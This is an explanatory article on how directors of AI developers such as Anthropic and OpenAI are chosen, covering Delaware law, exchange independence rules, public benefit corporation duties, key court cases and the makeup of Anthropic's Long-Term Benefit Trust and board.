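# Board independence at AI developers whose directors are chosen by investors, founders or trusts

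## Who chooses a company's directors, and what makes a director independent?

A board of directors is the group of people with final authority over a company. Directors approve strategy, hire the chief executive and can dismiss them, and they answer to whoever can vote them in or out. At an ordinary listed company, that is the shareholders as a whole. At most of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), it is a particular person or group. A trust with only a very small financial stake can elect a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a nonprofit appoints all the directors of the company that develops OpenAI's models. At other developers, founders or large investors hold the votes. Board independence is the ability of directors to judge a question on its merits even when the people who chose them, the managers they oversee or their own financial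 interests would favour a particular answer.

### What a board decides and how shareholders fill it

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporate statute sets the basic rules for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives as typical board decisions. Shareholders elect the directors but do not vote on these decisions, though some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's.

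Each director normally has one vote, and a majority of those present decides, provided enough directors attend. Whoever chooses four of the seven directors on a board can therefore expect to get their way if those four vote together. A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can give some directors more votes than others. The board can also delegate much of its power to a committee, which may have only one or two members, so committee membership matters as well as board membership.

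The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* sets the default rules for electing directors. Shareholders vote at an annual meeting, with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* notes that a director can win under this plurality rule without a majority of the votes. In an uncontested election, a candidate needs only one vote in favour.

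A holder with a bare majority of the votes can win far more than its share of the board seats. Suppose a company has 100 votes and nine seats. The holder of 51 votes casts 51 for each of its nine candidates, and the other holders can give no candidate more than 49, so the majority holder wins all nine seats. Delaware also permits cumulative voting, which multiplies each holder's votes by the number of seats and lets the holder concentrate them on a few candidates. The other holders then have 441 votes and can give four candidates about 110 each. The majority holder's 459 votes cannot keep all four out. But cumulative voting applies only if the company's charter provides for it, and few large companies choose it.

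Whoever elects a director can usually remove that director too. A majority of the votes can remove a director at any time and for any reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case the default rule requires cause. If one class of shares elected the director, only that class votes on removal without cause.

### How particular holders get the right to fill seats

An appointer is a person or body with the right to choose a director, and a nominee director is a director whom a particular appointer chose. A person or body can become an appointer in several ways, and a company can use more than one of them.

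The most common way for founders to control board elections in the technology industry is a class of shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and each of those carries 10 votes instead of one, the founder has 100 votes out of 190, or about 53%, and can fill every seat under the plurality rule. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both hold shares with extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

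A charter can also give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect a stated number of directors, whatever their share of the total vote and even if the stock is worth little. Anthropic's Class T stock, which belongs to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), exists to give the Trust this right. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel and helped design the arrangement, describe the stock's financial claim as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

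Investors often get their rights by contract instead. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers* lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a far-reaching example. MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, borrowed $28 million from two funds that already held about a quarter of its common stock. In return, the funds got the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, charter changes and the hiring and firing of management. The funds could later convert debt into stock and reach about 85% ownership, but the contract let them name the directors before converting any debt.

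Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint every OpenAI director when the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

A controller is a shareholder or body that can choose most of the directors, whatever its economic stake. The funds at MPower count as a controller, and so would the founder with 10 shares. Public shareholders are all other stockholders except the controller's allies. Delaware's statutory term, "controlling stockholder", is slightly wider. It covers anyone with a majority of the votes or a right to pick a majority of the board. It also covers a holder of at least a third of the votes who has managerial authority, if the two together give that holder as much power as a majority holder would have.

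### Independent of whom?

People often call a director "independent" without saying of whom or what. At least three kinds of ties can compromise a director's judgment: a tie to the company's management, a tie to whoever appointed the director, and a financial interest in the company. A director without one of these ties may still have another.

Joan Pettit, an invented director, is a retired hospital executive who sits on the seven-member board of an AI developer. She is independent of management because she has never worked for the company, has no relatives there, receives nothing from it except her director's fee, and can't be removed by the chief executive.

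Pettit was appointed by an investment fund with the right to fill four of the seven seats. The same fund chose her for the boards of three other companies, her fees from those boards are most of her income, and the fund can remove her from this one at any time. She is therefore not independent of the fund. Suppose the developer is negotiating to buy computing capacity from another company that the fund owns. Pettit may well judge the price fairly, but she has a good deal to lose by annoying the fund, and the other shareholders can't tell whether that affected her vote.

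Pettit owns no stock in the developer, so she is financially independent of it. She would lose that independence if the company gave her share options worth several million dollars, even if her relations with management and the fund stayed the same.

### What the stock exchanges test

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, where most large American companies list, both require a majority of a company's directors to be independent. Their definitions of independence mostly concern a director's ties to the company and the people who run it.

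Under the NYSE's listing manual (2026), a director counts as independent only if the board decides that they have no "material relationship" with the company. This covers personal ties as well as ties through another organisation in which the director is an officer, a partner or a shareholder. A director is automatically disqualified if, within the last three years, they worked for the company or a close relative was one of its executive officers. The same applies if they or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, not counting director's fees. Other tests cover links to the company's auditor, executives who sit on the pay committees of each other's companies, and employment at a firm that does substantial business with the company, meaning payments above $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater.

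Under Nasdaq's Rule 5605, a director is not independent if they are an executive officer or employee, or if they have a relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent judgment. Nasdaq's automatic tests are much like the NYSE's, with the same three-year period for employment and the same $120,000 limit, but its limit for business payments is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more.

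Pettit easily passes these tests. No item on either list concerns who chose her or who can remove her. Even a partner in the fund could qualify, because neither exchange disqualifies a director just for owning stock. According to the NYSE's commentary, "the concern is independence from management", so a large shareholding is not a bar by itself. As a partial exception, the NYSE counts a parent company in the same consolidated group as part of the listed company, so an employee of a corporate parent fails. But a founder is not a parent company, and an investment fund usually does not consolidate the companies it invests in.

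The NYSE also requires companies to have a nominating committee of directors who pass its independence test. The committee finds and proposes candidates for the board. If a contract or a class of stock gives an outsider the right to name a director, that choice need not go through the committee.

Delaware law has a test for independence from a controller, which applies when the controller has an interest in a transaction. At a listed company, the law presumes a director to be disinterested if the board finds that the director would meet the exchange's criteria with the controller substituted for the company. Pettit would probably meet the numerical limits in this version too, since the fund never employed her and her fees came from the other companies. It is harder to say whether her three earlier appointments amount to a material relationship with the fund. Her own board would decide that,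 and the fund can remove four of its seven members at will. Under the statute, the fact that an interested party nominated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence against that director's independence.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani disagree with this approach. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), they argue that when a controller decides who gets and keeps a board seat, directors have an incentive to go along with the controller's wishes, whatever their other ties. The statute doesn't rule out their argument, since it provides only that nomination alone proves nothing. But a shareholder who wants to overturn the presumption must present particular facts about the director, and an incentive shared by every nominee director does not meet that requirement.

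### The controlled-company exemption

Even the rules on independence from management have a large exemption. If one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors, the exchanges class the business as a controlled company. It then doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or only independent directors on its nominating committee and its compensation committee, which sets executives' pay. (The exchanges use "independent" to mean free of ties to the company and its management.) The threshold is based on votes for directors, regardless of how much of the company the holder owns. Anthropic uses the exemption because the Trust can elect most of its board, as Reuters reported in a story carried by KSL. A company that loses controlled status has up to a year to comply in full.

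Nasdaq's commentary justifies the exemption on the grounds that owning most of a company gives a shareholder the right to select directors and control certain decisions. This argument is reasonable for a parent that owns 80% of a subsidiary, but weaker for a founder with a tenth of the shares, and weaker still for a trust whose stock is worth almost nothing.

The audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and its outside auditor, gets no such exemption. The NYSE's rules require it to have at least three members, all of whom must pass the exchange's test. They must also satisfy a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, set out in the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*. Under that rule, members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be "affiliated" with it. A person is affiliated if they control the company,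 or if they are an executive officer, general partner, managing member or director-employee of a body that does. Someone who owns no more than 10% of any class of the company's voting shares and is not one of its executive officers is not treated as controlling it. Someone who owns more than 10% may or may not control it.

This is the only listing requirement that directly covers ties to a controller, and it covers only some of them. It would keep a general partner of the fund that chose Pettit off the audit committee, but Pettit herself could serve, because she is neither an officer nor an employee of the fund and the rule does not treat being chosen by it as a tie. A controlled company with nine directors could therefore fill six seats with its own executives and the other three with people in Pettit's position.

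### Public benefit corporations, and safety against revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a public benefit written into their charters. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may also consider other people's interests, but only as far as doing so benefits the stockholders financially.

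The statute does not say how much weight directors should give each of the three interests, and the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, has shown that it will leave them a lot of room to decide. In July 2026 it ruled on a suit that some stockholders of MPower, a PBC, had brought against the directors who approved its financing. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the best price reasonably available. The court held that this duty cannot apply to a PBC, whose directors have more than price to consider. A PBC director's balancing decision stands if it is informed, disinterested and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". As Cooley explains, the stockholders lost partly because they complained only about the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other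 two interests.

Only stockholders, not the people the public benefit is meant to help, can sue to enforce the balance. They need to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported for Anthropic, 2% would be $30 billion. In practice, the balance is whatever a majority of the directors honestly think it is, so it matters a lot who they are and what they stand to gain or lose.

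Directors of an AI developer could face a conflict when a new model is ready to sell and a competitor is about to launch, but the safety team wants two more months of testing. The managers have promised the release to customers. An investor with seats on the board may want strong sales before a share offering, and directors who own stock would also gain from those sales. Neither the exchanges nor the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute treats a director's stock as a conflict in itself. Investors also have reason to care how boards handle such conflicts, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) included the company's PBC status.

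Safety and revenue do not always conflict. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director with no ties to anyone might accept that argument and vote to release a model. Independence removes some bad reasons for a decision, but it does not ensure that directors have good ones or that the decision will last. Fortune quotes a critic of OpenAI's former board, whose members did not trust Sam Altman, the chief executive, to lead the company safely. The critic observes that Altman is still there, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading researchers have gone, and that safety seems to be worse off for the attempt to remove him.

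## What does a director owe to the investor or trust that chose them?

Joan Pettit, the retired hospital executive whom a fund put on an AI developer's board, legally owes that fund no more than she owes any other stockholder. Directors of a Delaware company owe fiduciary duties, the legal duties of people who look after someone else's interests, to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, not for themselves or whoever got them the seat. Even holders of a majority of the shares cannot give directors orders between elections. Laster (2013), a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* that directors "need not cater to stockholder whim".

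Pettit has only this one set of duties, because she holds no post at the fund. A partner in the fund would have a second set, owed to the people whose money the fund invests. The partner can fulfil both sets while the fund and the company have the same interests, but no vote can satisfy both when those interests diverge. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that owing a duty to one party does not reduce the duty owed to another. The same logic would apply to a trustee who also sat on the company's board, or to someone who served on both a foundation's board and the board that the foundation appoints.

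### The sale of Trados

Trados, a translation software company, raised venture capital from 2000 onwards. Its investors received preferred stock and the right to name directors. The preferred stock carried a liquidation preference, a right to collect a fixed sum from any sale of the company before the common stockholders receive anything.

A preference of this kind can make investors want to sell when other stockholders would rather wait. Laster borrows an example from the law professors Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried. A start-up has $50 million in preferences, and in a year it will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal odds. A buyer offers $45 million today, the average of the two. The preferred stockholders would collect all of it. If the company carries on, they can expect $25 million (half of $50 million), and the common stockholders can expect $20 million (half of the remaining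 $40 million). So the preferred stockholders want to sell and the common stockholders don't, although the company's expected value is the same either way.

By 2004 the Trados investors were in a similar position. Revenue was growing but the company was losing money, and Sameer Gandhi, a director and a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, hoped at best to recover part of Sequoia's investment. The board dismissed the chief executive, looked for buyers and adopted a plan that gave top managers a share of any sale price ahead of all the stockholders. In July 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million. The managers received $7.8 million and the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million of the $57.9 million due to them. The common stockholders received nothing, though they would have received $2.1 million without the managers' plan. Under the plan, the sale price had to exceed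 $66.5 million before they received anything.

A common stockholder sued, and the court examined the seven directors one at a time. Two were managers, who gained $2.3 million and $1.1 million from the plan, plus jobs with the buyer. Three, including Gandhi, had joined the board as partners in the investing funds, and Laster found from their messages and testimony that they wanted to exit for the funds' sake. Sequoia had named Joseph Prang to the board, though he held no post there, and it had worked with him repeatedly and backed the company he ran. Laster found that this history had left Prang with a sense of "owingness", and that the $220,633 he received from the sale also mattered to him. The last director, Klaus-Dieter Laidig, was a consultant whom another investor had named, and he sat on the boards of two more of that investor's companies. He is the director most like Pettit, and the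 plaintiff didn't contest his independence.

Courts normally review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, which upholds any rational decision by informed directors acting in good faith. Because six of Trados's seven directors were compromised, the defendants instead had to prove "entire fairness", meaning a fair process and a fair price. The process was unfair because the investors' directors had pursued the sale so that the investors could use their special rights, and there was no sign that anyone had tried to treat the common stockholders fairly. But the defendants won because the price was fair. The common stock had no value under Trados's own business plan, and unpaid dividends added 8% a year to the investors' preference, so the common stockholders lost nothing of value in the sale.

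The duty of loyalty therefore had some force at Trados, since the directors had to defend the sale at trial eight years later. But the court excused their unfair process because the result was fair, so a nominee who puts the appointer first may escape liability if the other stockholders would have received nothing anyway. This test would be even harder to apply to a rushed release of an AI model, because a court would have no sale price to appraise.

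### What a nominee may tell the appointer

Much of the evidence about the investors' motives at Trados came from the directors' reports to their funds. In June 2004 Gandhi told Sequoia that the board had recruited a chief executive to grow the company profitably or sell it, and that he expected a sale within 18 months.

Delaware law generally allows directors to report to the investor that chose them. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery said that when everyone understands a director to be a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Directors can see nearly everything, including the company's legal advice. The court limited this sharing in *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024). Carl Icahn's investment funds had nominated a director at the gene-sequencing company Illumina. The court held that he could not pass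 the company's privileged legal advice to the funds, because they had neither a contractual right to the seat nor enough votes of their own to fill it, and he was not their fiduciary.

A director who is allowed to share information still can't use it against the company. If Pettit's fund owns the business selling computing capacity to the developer, she would breach her duty of loyalty by telling the fund the highest price the board would pay. The other directors can't secretly leave her out to prevent this, but under *Kalisman* the board can withhold material if she agreed to limits beforehand, if it openly forms a committee without her, or if she and the company are so clearly in dispute that she can't expect to share its lawyers.

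Public shareholders have no such channel. They can ask to inspect company records, but Delaware narrowed that right in 2025. Shareholders preparing a lawsuit can no longer use it to obtain directors' emails, text messages or informal communications, as *How to Control Controller Conflicts* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2025) points out.

### Why the power to remove a director still matters

The duty of loyalty governs how Pettit votes, but it does not oblige the fund to keep her. If she votes against the computing contract, the fund can generally replace her the next day without giving a reason, and her successor can help revive the contract. The possibility of removal also gives directors a reason to vote as their appointer wants.

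Directors can feel pressure to comply without being threatened. Bebchuk and Kastiel observe that a well-advised controller would never name disobedience as the reason for dropping a director. Directors can work out the risk for themselves, which leaves no threat for a court to find. Threats occasionally come to light, as in Dole Food (2015), where the Court of Chancery described how a controlling shareholder threatened a director who had opposed its proposal. A director who doesn't need the fees or expect other appointments can resist such pressure more easily.

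Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, define accountability to investors as investors' power to replace the people in charge, and treat fiduciary duties separately. On that definition, a nominee is accountable to the appointer but owes legal duties to others as well. A trust that can remove directors has the same power over them, even if it has no investment to protect.

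### Senate Bill 21

For years Delaware's courts disagreed about which approvals could spare a controller's deal from the fairness test. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court settled the question for freezeouts, in which a controller buys out all the other stockholders. To be reviewed under the business judgment rule instead, a freezeout needed the approval of both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the public stockholders' votes. In 2024, in a case about the dating company Match Group, the court applied the same requirement to other deals that give a controller a benefit the other stockholders don't share. The legislature overturned that decision in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21).

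The new section 144 of the Delaware Code protects a conflicted decision, other than a freezeout, if either a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested stockholders approves it. The committee must have at least two directors, all of whom the board has found to be disinterested, and the power to negotiate and reject the deal. A majority of the committee must approve the deal in good faith, without gross negligence and with knowledge of the material facts. For the stockholder vote, the deal must be conditional on a majority of the votes cast by stockholders with no stake in it. After either approval, a court cannot award damages or block the deal because the directors or the controller breached a fiduciary duty. A court can still uphold a deal with neither approval if it is fair, but a freezeout needs both approvals or proof of fairness.

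Under this system, much depends on which directors count as disinterested. SB 21 introduced a presumption that directors who meet the exchanges' independence criteria are disinterested, which only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome. It also introduced a rule that nomination alone is not evidence that a director is interested. The presumption applies only at listed companies, but the nomination rule also covers private ones.

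One practical argument for the nomination rule is that if nomination alone disqualified a director, a controller that elects the whole board could never form an independent committee. But the rule also lets the controller choose who sits on that committee. A board like that of Trados, with one unchallenged director, would need only one more, and the investors could pick that person too.

Section 144 covers a company's deals with a controlling stockholder and benefits that go to that stockholder but not to the others. Anthropic's Trust appears to be a controlling stockholder, because its stock elects a majority of the board. But a decision to release or delay a model would not usually give the Trust a benefit that other stockholders lack, so the decision would need no special approval, and a court would ordinarily review it under the business judgment rule.

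Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 within weeks. In April 2024 Clearway had bought assets from its majority stockholder for $117 million, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Rutledge alleged that the company had overpaid. According to the undisputed facts in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), a committee of directors whom the board considered independent under NYSE standards had approved the purchase, and stockholders had not voted on it. After *Match*, the committee's approval alone would not have avoided a fairness review. Under SB 21 it could be enough, because the law also covers earlier transactions unless a suit over them was already pending or complete by February 17, 2025.

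Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery and eliminated stockholders' existing claims. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court held that Chancery could still hear these claims and that the legislature had only changed the standard for granting relief. It also held that applying the new standard to past deals did not take away a vested right. The court ruled only on these constitutional questions, not on whether Clearway had overpaid.

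Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, once compared independent directors facing a controller to chimpanzees facing an 800-pound gorilla that wants the rest of the bananas. Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that directors who won't stand up to a controller in a freezeout won't do so in other deals either. They think the law is incoherent because it treats directors who depend on a controller as unfit to approve a freezeout alone, but still relies on them to approve the controller's other deals.

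In 2022, Strine, Lawrence Hamermesh and Jack Jacobs argued that only freezeouts should need both approvals. In other deals, they thought, directors' concern for their reputations would restrain a controller, and courts would block any deal the controller had used threats to get. Bebchuk and Kastiel answer that large investors watch smaller deals less closely than freezeouts, so reputation should matter less in them. They also say that SB 21 would prevent a court from stepping in even if evidence of threats emerged. The statute may still let a court step in, because it requires the committee to act in good faith and its definition of a material interest includes avoiding a detriment, which could apply to a director under threat.

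Supporters of SB 21 mainly stress predictability. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*, the law firm Paul, Weiss welcomes clear guidance for people negotiating deals, and Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes a period of uncertainty after *Match*. Potter Anderson, which represented the state in the Clearway case, also mentions concern that companies would leave Delaware, which earns substantial revenue from them.

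Predictability helps public shareholders too, since they bear part of the cost of lawsuits and abandoned deals. Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that a shareholder vote on every conflicted decision would be expensive and often poorly informed. For some decisions, they would instead rely on directors whom public shareholders help elect. But a clear rule can still let bad deals through, and its clarity isn't evidence that a committee will bargain hard.

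### Agreements that tie a board's hands

An appointer has less need for nominees who obey it if a contract lets it veto the board's decisions. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also had an agreement that required his approval for the board's major decisions. He had enough votes to replace the board, but the agreement let him block a decision without doing so, and a contract like this can stay in force after a founder loses his voting majority.

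A pension fund sued in 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), the fund objected that the agreement interfered with the board's management of the company. In 2024 Laster held that the agreement was invalid on its face. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the company's charter, rather than a private agreement, provides otherwise. Founders and investors could still limit a board's powers through the public charter, but many had used contracts instead. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, by Neff, Gerber and colleagues, says the decision cast doubt on thousands of agreements.

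The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which lets a company promise its stockholders not to act without someone's consent. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign such a contract. Stockholders of MPower, a student lender, relied on those duties when they sued over its financing.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery's *Moelis* decision because the pension fund had waited too long to challenge the terms of a stockholder agreement. A stockholder can challenge a void act at any time, but delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable one. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, explain that the distinction depends on whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result. The court found the agreement's terms voidable at most, so the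 delay of nearly nine years barred the claim. Debevoise notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. Cooley, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), expects the ruling to make similar challenges harder in practice.

An AI developer's list of directors may not show who has final authority over its decisions. A board with no ties to an investor might still need that investor's consent to raise money, merge or replace the chief executive.

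### How the duty changes at a public benefit corporation

The court in *Trados* judged the directors' conduct mainly against the interests of the common stockholders. Some scholars had proposed that directors should maximise the combined value of the common and preferred stock. Laster rejected the idea, partly because a duty to weigh several groups' interests makes directors less accountable. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance an even wider range of interests.

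Section 365 of the PBC statute, which contains the lenient test the court applied to MPower, also limits directors' personal liability. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance interests properly is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith when deciding who can be made to pay. Delaware companies can also use their charters to shield directors from damages for carelessness. Together, these protections mean that a PBC director without a conflict will usually pay nothing for balancing interests poorly.

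The lenient test protects only disinterested decisions, so the problem in *Trados* remains. A fund partner who votes for a sale that pays off the fund's preferred stock cannot escape closer review by mentioning the public benefit. A trust's nominee with no money at stake will usually get the lenient test, whichever way they vote. Fried and Reiter conclude that fiduciary duties do not stop the people guarding the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic from putting those missions ahead of profit. In most decisions, those duties would also allow a director to put profit first, although OpenAI's charter has a stricter rule for decisions about safety.

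The public cannot enforce the balance because, under section 365, directors do not owe someone a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A person injured by an AI model may have a claim against the company under other laws, but can't sue the directors for giving safety too little weight. One practical reason for this rule is that everyone has an interest in a benefit to humanity, so anyone might otherwise have a claim, including competitors who wanted to delay a release.

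Only stockholders with enough shares to meet the threshold can sue. They have a financial reason to complain if the board gives up too much profit, but much less reason if it gives up too little. The statute requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company need not publish the report or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

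A trust that holds stock in the company may also fall short of the threshold for suing on the public's behalf if its holding is small and worth almost nothing. In practice, it would then have to protect the public benefit through its power to elect and remove directors.

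## How is Anthropic's board chosen?

Under the structure Anthropic adopted for its November 2026 listing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The company's co-founders control the vote for the other three, so people who buy shares on the stock market cannot decide any seat by themselves. The Trust can do little except elect and remove directors. Its stock carries no claim on profits and no vote on most stockholder business, and its trustees cannot give the company orders.

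### Why Anthropic created the Trust

When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it argued that directors have a strong incentive to put stockholders' returns first, even at a public benefit corporation, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic thought this mattered more for AI than for most products, because many of the people AI could help or hurt are neither customers nor investors. It designed the Trust as a stockholder that would have no money at stake and could hold directors accountable for the company's effects on those people.

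Anthropic did not expect the trustees to involve themselves in everyday business. It had in mind cases such as a future model that might be dangerous but would earn more if it reached the market first. The Trust could ensure that the company's leaders still had a reason to test it for catastrophic risks.

The documents for Anthropic's 2021 Series A, an early fundraising round, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company and its lawyers redesigned the committee as a trust. At the close of a later round, the Series C, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock for the Trust alone.

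The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a goal rather than beneficiaries. Its goal mirrors Anthropic's own and, according to Morley and colleagues, includes the pursuit of profit as well as the public benefit. A trustee who wanted to shut the company down regardless of the consequences would therefore have trouble reconciling that with the role. Since there are no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, the trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the Trust's terms. Groups of stockholders can also enforce them if they have owned enough of the company for long enough.

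### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. None had a financial stake in Anthropic.

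Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trustee who wants another year needs the votes of the other trustees, and Anthropic cannot simply refuse to renew the term. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they are less independent of its management. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, and they rely on the company for much of what they know. Morley and colleagues report that the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

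The Trust's membership has changed almost entirely since 2023. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained in 2024 that the Trust had replaced neither of them. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that the terms of Bahl and Robinson ended in January 2026, when Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. In July, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed four trustees: Shah, Cuéllar, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. A few weeks later Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three, not including Cuéllar. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October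 that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined.

That makes four known trustees on a body designed for five. If three trustees decide by majority vote, two people can choose most of Anthropic's board.

Kingston also thinks the trustees are strong on foreign policy and economic disruption but worries that they have less expertise in the risk of people losing control of an AI system, although Bernanke did endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise calls the Trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". A former central banker may be very good at the trustees' main task, which is choosing directors. But the trustees would probably struggle to tell whether those directors were handling a dangerous model badly unless they had someone who could follow the technical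 argument.

### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic planned to give the Trust a board majority in stages. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each increase was due after a set time or once the company had raised enough money. Anthropic wanted time to correct an experimental design, and it thought young companies often do best with fewer people to consult.

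The charter scheduled the last increase in the Trust's seats for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and described it in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. He reported that the Trust would gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November. For the third seat to come in November, the board must have determined by about March 2024 that the company had passed $6 billion. The Trust's right to a majority therefore arrived two and a half years before the deadline.

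| The Trust's right | Available from | First used |
|---|---|---|
| One of five directors | 2023 | Jay Kreps, announced May 2024 |
| Two of five | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| A majority | November 2024 | April 2026, on a board of seven |

The Trust was slow to choose all three directors. It had planned to elect its first in September 2023, but Anthropic announced the choice of Kreps, a software entrepreneur, eight months later. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined ten months after the Trust could have filled a second seat. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah attributed the choice to Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society. Hastings was an outsider, but he already agreed with the company's general direction, and said he was joining because he believed in its approach to developing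 AI.

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The Trust had gained the right to appoint a majority of directors seventeen months earlier.

The board had seven members by then, so a majority meant four. Three of the four were Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but it is not obvious who the fourth was. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, had joined in February, but Anthropic's announcement about him did not mention the Trust, while its announcements about Kreps and Hastings did. Kingston first took the April statement to mean that the Trust had chosen Liddell. After an exchange with Stein-Perlman, Kingston decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as the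 fourth.

Anthropic can hardly have counted both Liddell and Amodei as Trust appointees. With Kreps and Hastings, they would have made up four of the six directors before Narasimhan joined, so his appointment would not have created the majority. It matters which of the two Anthropic counted, because Liddell is an outsider, while Amodei helps run the company and is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If she was the fourth Trust appointee, only three of the seven directors were both chosen by the Trust and independent of management. Mowshowitz adds a small piece of evidence from the prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of its shares. He calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others, which suggests that the Trust may not be entirely free to choose who fills it.

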